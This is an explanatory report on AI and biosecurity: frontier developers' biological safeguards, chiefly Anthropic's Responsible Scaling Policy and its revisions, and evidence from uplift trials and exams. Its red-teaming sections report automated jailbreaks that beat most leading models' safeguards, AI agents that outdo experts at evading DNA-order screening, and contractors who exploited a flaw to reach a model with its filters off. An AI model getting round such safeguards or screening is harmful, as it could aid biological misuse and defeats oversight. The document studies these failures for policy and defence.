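# AI Developers' Biosecurity Safeguards and National Law

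## AI in biology and the bodies that make the rules

Biosecurity is the effort to stop people from making, obtaining or releasing harmful organisms and toxins, whether deliberately or without permission. For decades it dealt mostly with physical things, such as pathogen samples, laboratory equipment and the buildings that housed them. It now also covers AI systems, which can explain laboratory procedures, find faults in them and design new proteins. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have responded by writing their own rules to stop their models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. National legislatures have passed few rules that bind these companies on biology. The central question is therefore what in national law makes a company keep its promise to guard against biological misuse.

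### Language models and biological AI tools

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train general-purpose language models on vast amounts of text, and anyone who can type a question can use them. The same model can answer questions about a lease, a recipe or a failed cell culture. A harmless example from biology is CRISPR-GPT, a research system in which several language-model agents work together on gene editing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), reports that the system helped junior researchers plan their experiments and write out the steps, and that the edits worked.

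Biological AI tools are trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, and they predict or design biological molecules. ESM3, a protein model, generated the sequence of a working green fluorescent protein, a type of glowing molecule that biologists use as a marker under the microscope. Only 58% of the sequence matched that of the closest known fluorescent protein. Such work doesn't require a language model, and many of these tools have no chat window.

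Both kinds of system are dual-use, meaning they can be used for beneficial work and to cause harm. A language model's explanation of why an experiment failed is as useful to a dishonest student as to an honest one. The problem is more fundamental with a design tool, because it lies in what the tool optimises. Researchers made trivial changes to a drug-discovery model designed to avoid toxic molecules, and it proposed toxic ones instead. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, cites the case as an early demonstration of the problem.

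Language models and specialised design tools may change the danger in different ways. In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy group, brought together more than 50 specialists from universities, industry and government. The Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) records that several of them thought language models could enable more people to attempt sensitive work, while specialised design tools could extend what an already skilled group can do. Others replied that biology remains hard to do in practice, and that nobody can yet say with confidence how large either effect is.

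The safeguards differ too. A developer can train a chat model to refuse a dangerous request, but a protein model receives a sequence or a structure with no statement of purpose, so it has nothing to refuse. Chan and colleagues conclude that protection for biological tools has to come from leaving data out of training, controlling access and checking outputs, rather than from the model's own behaviour. A survey of 375 biological tools, cited by Bengio and colleagues, found that only 3% had any safeguards.

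The boundary between general-purpose models and specialised biological tools is getting harder to draw. AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision, can now operate biological tools for a user, and Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude has designed new proteins that bound their targets in laboratory tests. A rule written for one kind of system may therefore miss the other, or the two in combination. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) identifies such a gap in the European Union's AI Act: AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and several similar models have broad scientific uses but do not interact in human language, and may fall outside some of the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

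Uplift is the amount by which an AI system improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the other tools available to that person. If a model repeats what is already in a library textbook, the uplift may be close to zero, even if the text looks alarming. Researchers measure uplift by giving one group an AI system and another group only the internet, then setting both the same task. They usually substitute a harmless task for the dangerous one, partly because the dangerous one could breach national security law or a weapons treaty.

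### From a typed question to a living organism

Getting from an AI prompt to a physical organism takes four steps (information, design, ordered DNA and laboratory work), and different people control each one. In a benign example of the later steps, researchers used Evo and Evo 2, two models trained on DNA sequences, to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 proved viable in laboratory tests. Chan and colleagues, who describe this work, note that no published study has taken a new human pathogen from AI design to experimental confirmation.

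The AI developer has most of the control at the information step. It decides what goes into the training data, which requests the model refuses, what the filters on questions and answers block, and who may hold an account. Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities they treat as dangerous and what they will do about them. Cloud providers, which rent out the computers, may add their own checks, though Chan and colleagues find that providers verify their customers inconsistently.

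Much of that control disappears if the developer releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot see how people use the model on their own computers, and users can retrain it to weaken its refusals. The Federation of American Scientists points out that if somebody discovers an unacceptable capability after release, no one can restrict the copies already in circulation.

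Control over design is more scattered. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Google DeepMind limits its protein designer AlphaProteo to selected researchers, while other developers let anyone download their tools. Even if a government persuaded every frontier developer to behave perfectly, it would still have to consider most of these tools.

To turn a digital design into DNA, a customer can send the sequence to a commercial supplier, which makes the molecule and ships it. The supplier can therefore stop the order. Synthesis screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, before filling the orders. US government guidance, which the health department's preparedness office (ASPR) describes in *synthetic nucleic acid screening*, recommends that suppliers verify the legitimacy of people who receive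 worrying sequences and that all parties keep records of the transfers. A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA or RNA inside the user's own laboratory, so an outside supplier may never see the sequence. The same guidance therefore recommends that manufacturers of these machines build in a check on sequences and vet their buyers.

The last stage is laboratory work, which is controlled by the laboratory itself, its institution, its funders and, for the most dangerous pathogens, the state. The need for practical skill is a separate barrier. In a randomised study of 153 people, access to mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, though those with access got somewhat further through the intermediate stages. Those models are now more than a year old, and automation could also lower the barrier. Cloud laboratories use robots to run experiments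 for remote customers. Some screen the requests they receive, but the Federation of American Scientists warns that others do not.

Existing biosecurity law concentrates on pathogens and physical materials, so it is weaker at the beginning of this route, where AI developers work, than at the end.

### Six kinds of rule

Rules for AI and biology differ in who can change them and in what someone who breaks them could lose, though people often speak of them as if they were all alike.

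| Kind of rule | Who can change it | What happens to someone who breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company | Criticism and lost trust; a legal penalty only if a statute or contract supplies one |
| Industry standard | The trade group or standards body behind it | Possible loss of membership, certification or customers |
| Funding condition | The funding agency, or the government or legislature that instructs it | Loss of public money, sometimes a ban on future grants |
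| Executive policy | The government of the day | Discipline for officials; for outsiders, only consequences that existing law, contracts or grants allow |
| Statute | The legislature | Whatever penalties the text provides, such as fines or court orders |
| Treaty | The states that have joined it | Pressure from other states; companies answer only to the national laws that carry it out |

A safety framework is a company policy. The company writes it, interprets it and, unless an outside rule applies, judges its own compliance. The company can also amend the framework, so conduct that would have broken the old version may comply with the new one. International pledges have done little to change this. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, major developers made "if-then" promises to strengthen safeguards if a model shows a dangerous capability, but *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity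 Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) classes the arrangement as voluntary. A legislature can give such promises more weight through a transparency law, which requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents but does not prescribe particular safeguards.

DNA suppliers have longer experience with industry standards than AI developers do. After scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, private organisations began working out how to prevent misuse of the technique, and by the mid-2000s they had developed screening software that suppliers could use voluntarily. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) trace the practice from there in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. Screening costs money, so a firm that skips it can undercut a firm that does not. This helps to explain why industry is among the supporters of a legal requirement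 to screen, as Hopkins (2026) reports in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*.

The US government has so far relied on funding conditions instead. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that required recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from suppliers that met its screening terms. This condition was executive policy, and a new administration ordered a replacement for the framework in May 2025, as ASPR's page on the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records. Two months later Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, urged Congress in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) to put the funding requirement into statute to avoid "policy whiplash between administrations".

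The replacement DNA screening policy arrived in November 2026, 15 months after its deadline. Its penalties include up to five years without federal funding. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, and that a later administration can revise it. The US policy of July 2026 on high-risk life-sciences research likewise withholds federal support from some kinds of experiment (Nextgov, *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). Neither policy gives the government much leverage over an AI developer funded by private investment and subscriptions.

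A statute can bind people who seek nothing from the government, and a change of administration does not by itself undo it. China's Biosecurity Law of 2021 requires risk classification for biotechnology research and bars individuals from possessing controlled biological equipment, with penalties of up to 10 million yuan. But a statute's definitions limit its reach, and a ban on possessing equipment does not obviously apply to a company whose model answers questions about equipment. Treaties apply to companies even less directly. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits biological weapons, but its parties are states and it has no verification protocol.

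In 2025 several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, released models with extra biological safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. They did this under their own policies. If one of them now wanted to switch off the safeguards because they annoyed too many paying customers, it could rewrite its policy, and it would have no grant to lose. A biosecurity statute would matter only if it covered software as well as pathogens and materials. An AI statute would matter only if it required the company to keep the safeguards, or at least to honour what it had published. In August 2026 *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, was still recommending that the United States create a federal regulatory framework with binding safety requirements for advanced AI models.

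## How an AI company sets and revises its own biological safeguards

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first safety framework built on if-then promises, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Many of them used Anthropic's as a model, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis by Williams and Freund, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

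Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a useful example. The company sets a threshold, tests its models against it, builds safeguards, decides whether to release the models, and later revises any of this if it sees a reason to. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and addresses statutory requirements that differ from it in separate documents.

### Two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

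Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats chemical and biological weapons together and has two thresholds for them. A model crosses the threshold for non-novel weapons if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

The threshold for novel weapons concerns well-funded teams. The main barrier to developing a new weapon is currently a shortage of people who know how, and a model crosses this threshold if it can do the work of those people. According to Anthropic's footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, the weapon would have to be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, and the model might replace hundreds of experts. Anthropic compares what the team could do with the model to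 what it could have done using only the best AI models of 2023. This fixed baseline is sensible, because otherwise each new generation of AI would make the next one look less dangerous by comparison.

Crossing a threshold has different consequences for Anthropic's own plans and for what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| | Non-novel weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do | Maintain or improve its existing "ASL-3" protections | Apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses; identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and send policymakers recommendations on detection and response |
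| What Anthropic recommends for every frontier developer | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the product or by stealing the model | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, which would probably require security good enough to stop most state-backed thieves |

ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards it first activated in May 2025. For non-novel weapons, Anthropic's plan is nearly the same as its recommendation. The company expects to meet that recommendation continuously, though it offers no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting.

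For models that cross the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equal to level 4 on a scale devised by RAND, a US research institute, but it does not promise to reach that level alone. It could therefore release such a model with weaker security than it recommends and still comply with its own policy. It would have to discuss the shortfall in a Risk Report, a public assessment that it issues every three to six months.

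### Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

Anthropic's own specialists test the models and write the assessment. The policy does not fix in advance which tests they must use or what score would mean a model has crossed the threshold. The first version specified the tests, but in October 2024 Anthropic replaced them with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was still well short of the threshold. It did so because fixed tests could miss new dangers or set off alarms too early, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The new approach is a reasonable way to run a laboratory, but it gives outsiders no pass mark against which to check the company's conclusion.

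Conclusions about a model's biological risk have also become harder to reach. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy in February, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a physical laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. In doubtful cases, the company has added the safeguards anyway.

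With Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, Anthropic's doubt shifted from the non-novel-weapons threshold to the novel-weapons threshold. The company treated the model as past the non-novel threshold. It judged that the model had not crossed the novel one, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

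For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again decided that the model fell short. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an assessment of the public evidence, the decision depended mostly on exercises in which people worked with the model and found its strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance inadequate. Whoever weighs results like these works for a company with a product to launch. The old policy made this conflict of interest worse, because declaring a threshold crossed could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it. Williams and Freund list this incentive among the company's own reasons for rewriting the policy.

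### What the safeguards do

The ASL-3 protections work in layers, so that one can catch what another misses. In a plan from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page, the company described four of them:

- Access controls determine which safeguards apply to which users. Most people get the standard set. Anthropic can relax it for a partner after checking that the partner is trustworthy and the purpose beneficial.
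- Classifiers, which are separate AI models, read each request and each answer in real time. They update their score as the answer appears, so they can stop it halfway.
- Slower monitoring takes place afterwards. A cheap model might scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one.
- A response team deals with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. It can retrain the classifiers against a new trick, or adjust the model's instructions until a fix is ready.

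Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, lists the protections then in place, including classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. In Version 3.4, Anthropic also promises red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack the safeguards, and threat intelligence, in which they investigate people who misuse the models. In its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), Anthropic presents cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to estimate how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of the harm in each.

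None of this helps if someone steals the model's weights (its trained parameters) and runs them elsewhere, so ASL-3 also includes a security standard. The 2024 plan required several people to authorise access to the weights, and made that access temporary. Staff computers would run only approved software, and Anthropic would plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3. The threats covered by the standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state. The revision extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, which defeats the safeguards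 across the board, than from theft. The argument is fair, but the timing shows how easily a company can adjust a standard just before it has to meet it.

Safeguards also hinder honest users, because a classifier that blocks dangerous biology will also block some homework and cancer research. After launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic consulted experts inside and outside the company, redrew the line between harmful and acceptable biology, and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the new version blocks many fewer benign requests, and that the company checked that it still generally catches harmful ones. Anthropic decided how much extra risk, if any, to accept in exchange for blocking fewer benign requests.

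### Who approves a release

At Anthropic, specialists draft the Risk Report, colleagues look for flaws in it, and trusted outsiders usually comment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead. Afterwards they send their decision to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of those directors.

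The two executives cannot approve the report alone if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, meaning that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' AI already poses. The board and the Trust must then give explicit approval. This is a useful check because people in a hurry can easily accept the argument that other companies are doing the same thing.

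Anthropic schedules its Risk Reports by date, so it may release a new model between two of them. If that model is significantly more capable than those whose biological and other risks the company has already analysed publicly, it must publish a separate analysis at release. The Responsible Scaling Officer must also approve relevant development and deployment decisions.

Outside reviewers have a smaller role. The policy requires an external review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic defines "highly capable" by a model's ability to automate AI research, so a model could cross both biological thresholds without triggering a required review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request an external review since April 2026, but it did not request one for the August 2026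 report.

Anthropic has run some reviews as pilots. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the part of the February report on automated research and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The mistake was small and unrelated to biology, but it is the kind of error a second reader is meant to catch.

Employees provide another check. At least 200 of them must receive each Risk Report in full, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

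### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record what has changed, but it does not have to give the public advance notice. It has issued nine versions since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Most of the revisions were modest, but version 3.0, in February 2026, was a complete rewrite.

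The biggest loss in version 3.0 was the implied promise to pause. Anthropic had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, but it dropped that language. It also stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead of current models, and it moved RAND's level 4 security from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of risks as well, and the policy does not explain why.

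In return, Anthropic introduced the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it calls ambitious but achievable. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promised to report whether it meets them. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if that safeguard is clearly better and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor. The rewrite weakened promises about future models but left the existing ASL-3 protections in place.

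### Anthropic's argument for dropping the pause

Anthropic starts from the fact that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. Suppose one company pauses to build better safeguards while its competitors carry on. The competitors with the weakest protections then set the pace. The company that paused falls behind, so it can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models and loses influence over what happens next. The world could end up less safe than if the company had kept going. Economists call this a collective action problem, because each company would be better off if all of them held back but worse off if it held back alone. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

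Anthropic had hoped that other companies and governments would act on the evidence it published when a model crossed a threshold. This mostly did not happen, because the test results were too ambiguous to persuade people and US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The strongest safeguards were also more than one company could achieve alone. RAND describes its level 5 security as "currently not possible" and thinks it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined its future safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

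This argument's strength depends on how much the safeguard burdens the company. Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 protections on its own and considers their burden reasonable, and a competitor's carelessness was no reason to drop them. The argument is much stronger for security that can withstand state attackers, which could slow a company for months or years. It also depends on the company being more responsible than its rivals, which most companies believe they are.

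Anthropic kept two conditional promises to delay. If it has a clear lead, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can already make such an argument, it will hold back until its own safeguards are as good. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, so a model's biological abilities would not trigger either one. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases. In April 2026 it amended the policy to make clear that it can pause whenever it thinks fit, which it and any other company could already do.

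### GovAI researchers' objections and their change of mind

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first, mainly because they worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have broken a well-known promise and might have led regulators to intervene. A pause would have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously. They doubt that anyone will react as strongly to a Risk Report in which the company calls the danger unacceptably high and then justifies going ahead.

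They also think the old promise was weaker than it looked. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor being on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. In 2024 it widened the exception, in a footnote, to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people believed the promise was binding, Anthropic did not correct them, and some trust the company less as a result.

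Williams and Freund also argue that if no company can act alone, the logical answer is regulation, and they find Anthropic's lobbying for it too weak given the company's own argument. They say Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on its rivals, such as a minimum budget for the goals in its Roadmap or a board vote before releasing models above a certain level of capability. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments and skip the new reports.

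Williams and Freund nevertheless ended up with a more favourable view, largely because of the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it believed it would then lose its place at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to play down the extra risk from each release. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. Williams and Freund prefer being honest about dropping the promise to keeping a commitment that nobody would follow. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why the company decided to proceed. When Williams and Freund wrote, no other frontier developer did this in a structured way.

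They give the change conditional approval and write that whether it does any good depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out.

### A new definition of the novel-weapons threshold

When Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February, it applied the novel-weapons threshold to models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to develop and use weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. In May, version 3.3 changed the threshold to require that a model "functionally substitute" for scarce experts.

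The revised threshold includes weapons as harmful as COVID-19, where previously they had to be far worse. But it no longer includes models that give a team a great deal of help without replacing a world-class specialist. This matters because Anthropic believes that its models may already provide significant help to such teams. Under the February wording, the company would have had to argue about how destructive the resulting weapons could be, but now it can reply that its models are no substitute for the specialist.

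In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), considers the replacement of experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring the others. Mowshowitz now expects any leading developer whose model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless to change the threshold or find another way around it. Mowshowitz also expects developers to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed a threshold, even if it technically had not. On this view, the thresholds are a fair guide to what companies worry about but a poor guide to what they will do, which if-then commitments were meant to settle in advance.

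The change had limited consequences. If Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic's own plan would have required the company to extend ASL-3-strength protections to more uses and to advise policymakers. Security against state attackers would still have been only a recommendation.

### Eleven months without filters

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed the biggest known failure of the company's biological safeguards. Anthropic pays outside contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers, which it uses in training. The classifiers that block biological weapons content did not run at all on the contractors' platforms from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with ASL-3 protections, until April 2026. The failure was unrelated to where the thresholds were set.

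About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an account of the report. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. A software setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and also stopped the system from recording suspicious exchanges and sending them for review.

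Anthropic's rules allow exemptions from the classifiers. Since 2024 the policy had let the company relax its standard safeguards for internal work and for sufficiently trusted users if it used access controls and monitoring instead. Both were deficient on the contractor platforms. Outside vendors had vetted the workers, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the relatively unskilled attackers covered by the non-novel threshold. Anthropic thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors before April 2026.

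To check whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might be dual-use and no clearly concerning misuse. The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

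That is fairly reassuring, though it relies on one Anthropic model to find the bad conversations and on Anthropic employees to judge them. But Anthropic concluded that other gaps of the same kind were now more likely to exist. It had published its February Risk Report while this gap was still open, and had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

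In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models, with no biological classifiers running. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took model weights or customer data.

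Both episodes give some support to Williams and Freund's favourable view of the Risk Reports. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the reports but changed his mind because Anthropic was revealing alarming things that it did not have to disclose. But the first report missed the gap, which the company discovered only after 11 months. About once a year, Anthropic hires an outside firm to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The review does not cover substantive outcomes, so a reviewer could confirm that every report came out on time without noticing that the filters were off.

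An earlier review shows another weakness of self-supervision, which is that a company can relax a requirement it has failed to meet. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four instances where it had not fully met the letter of its requirements. For example, it had finished one set of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged that each lapse posed minimal risk, which seems correct. It then began tracking the missing techniques, and it addressed the lateness by extending the interval between tests from three months to six.

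Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will check their own systems for the same gaps. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's lapse was unusual.

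## What tests of biological risk show and who sees the results

Developers and outside researchers measure a model's biological risk in three main ways. They give the model an exam, ask experts to try to get dangerous help from it, or compare how well people do a task with and without it. In 2025 and 2026 these methods produced results that seem to conflict, mostly because they measure different things.

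### Knowledge tests

Most of the exams focus on practical laboratory problems. In ProtocolQA, testers alter or delete a step in a published procedure, describe the failed result, and ask the model which step to fix. In the Virology Capabilities Test, the model must help with virology experiments that have gone wrong. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) also describes, covers practical knowledge of the pathogens that most worry biosecurity experts. Each question in the last two exams lists several statements, and the model must pick out every correct one, so guessing rarely works.

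Models overtook human experts on these exams some time ago. Chan and colleagues cite a top model score of 43.8% on the virology test, against 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own specialities. Even Code World Model, a model built for programming, matched the experts on both the virology and pathogen tests, though it did no better than other open-source models. SecureBio, a nonprofit that helped develop the tests, describes a stronger model in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. GPT-5.6 Sol beat every model SecureBio had previously examined on three of four knowledge tests. OpenAI released it to a limited group of organisations in June 2026 and has since moved on to its GPT-6 series.

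A high score shows that the model has the information, but not that a beginner would know what to ask, notice a wrong answer or manage the work by hand. A low score is reassuring only if the model tried to answer. When SecureBio tested another model before release, two older models, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, outscored it on two exams after the testers corrected for refusals. The older models had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. Counting refusals as mistakes would have made their scores misleadingly low, but the correction is imperfect too, because the questions a model answers may be easier than the ones it refuses.

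Some newer tests give an AI agent a whole job. *ABC-Bench* (2026) compared agents with biologists who had doctorates or equivalent industry experience. The biologists had up to five hours for each task and received $200 for each one they finished, and the testers used screenshots to check that none of them used AI. Each model attempted each task ten times. Chan and colleagues report that every agent beat the median expert at designing DNA fragments, evading the screening of DNA orders and automating laboratory work. In three follow-up experiments, a robot followed instructions written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high and assembled DNA with the expected sequences. These experiments are better evidence than an exam score, but they took place in a working laboratory with people who knew how to run one.

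### Expert red-teaming

Expert red-teamers may attack a model's safeguards or test a model without them. In Anthropic's exercises with Mythos 5.1, participants worked with an unguarded model and judged how good its help was. Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none. The results also depend on who takes part and how long they have.

Early exercises gave little cause for alarm. RAND had teams plan biological attacks with and without a language model and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The teams used models that are now several generations old.

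In July 2026 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs*. The researchers trained one model to write prompts that get past other models' safeguards, then used it against 14 leading systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. On a set of 200 broad requests about biological misuse, the attacks eventually succeeded on every request against ten of the 14 systems. On a set of 100 more specialised requests, they eventually succeeded on every request against three. The researchers report lower success rates of 60% against GPT-5.5 and 26% against Claude Opus 4.8.

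These figures measure how well safeguards hold and provide little evidence about uplift. Another AI model and some simple rules determined whether an answer was dangerous, and no comparison group attempted the same work without AI. The paper also contradicts itself on an important point. According to its abstract, the laboratory physically made some of the AI-generated designs, but according to its introduction, biosafety rules prevented this. The evidence that safeguards fail is therefore much stronger than the evidence about what would happen after they fail. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since, and the results don't show whether those models have better safeguards.

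### Trials with novices

A controlled trial comes closest to measuring uplift because it has a comparison group. The largest one in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found no significant benefit from AI among 153 novices. The participants, mostly undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

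Participants received goals, a stocked laboratory and an inventory that included useless materials, and had to work out the rest without being taught the techniques. The tasks modelled the stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless substitute in place of a pathogen. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

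The trial was too small to show whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues designed it assuming completion rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it, but so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be a slight hindrance or a substantial benefit, though a benefit is more likely.

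Other results favour the AI group. At 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more members of the AI group than of the internet group reached the stage. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and confidence in AI fell among participants with access to it and rose among those without.

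On-screen tasks produced a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight biology test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The models, which included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were about the same age as those in the laboratory trial. Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that had expert scores. On the virology test, novices averaged 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while the experts scored 22.2%.

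In the study's adjusted figures, novices' accuracy was roughly 5% without AI and 17% with it, so it rose a little more than threefold and they still got most answers wrong. The headline result, that AI made novices "4.16 times more accurate", is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so at 5% accuracy they are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives about 0.22, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18%.

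The design was also weaker than the laboratory trial's. Ten of the 57 participants did all the written tests, alternating between having AI and not having it in a fixed order. Only the 47 who did the coding tasks were randomly assigned. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of the people with AI had little difficulty with the models' safeguards, but this figure includes everyone who gave no sign of difficulty. That is weaker evidence than a record of people trying to get past a refusal and succeeding.

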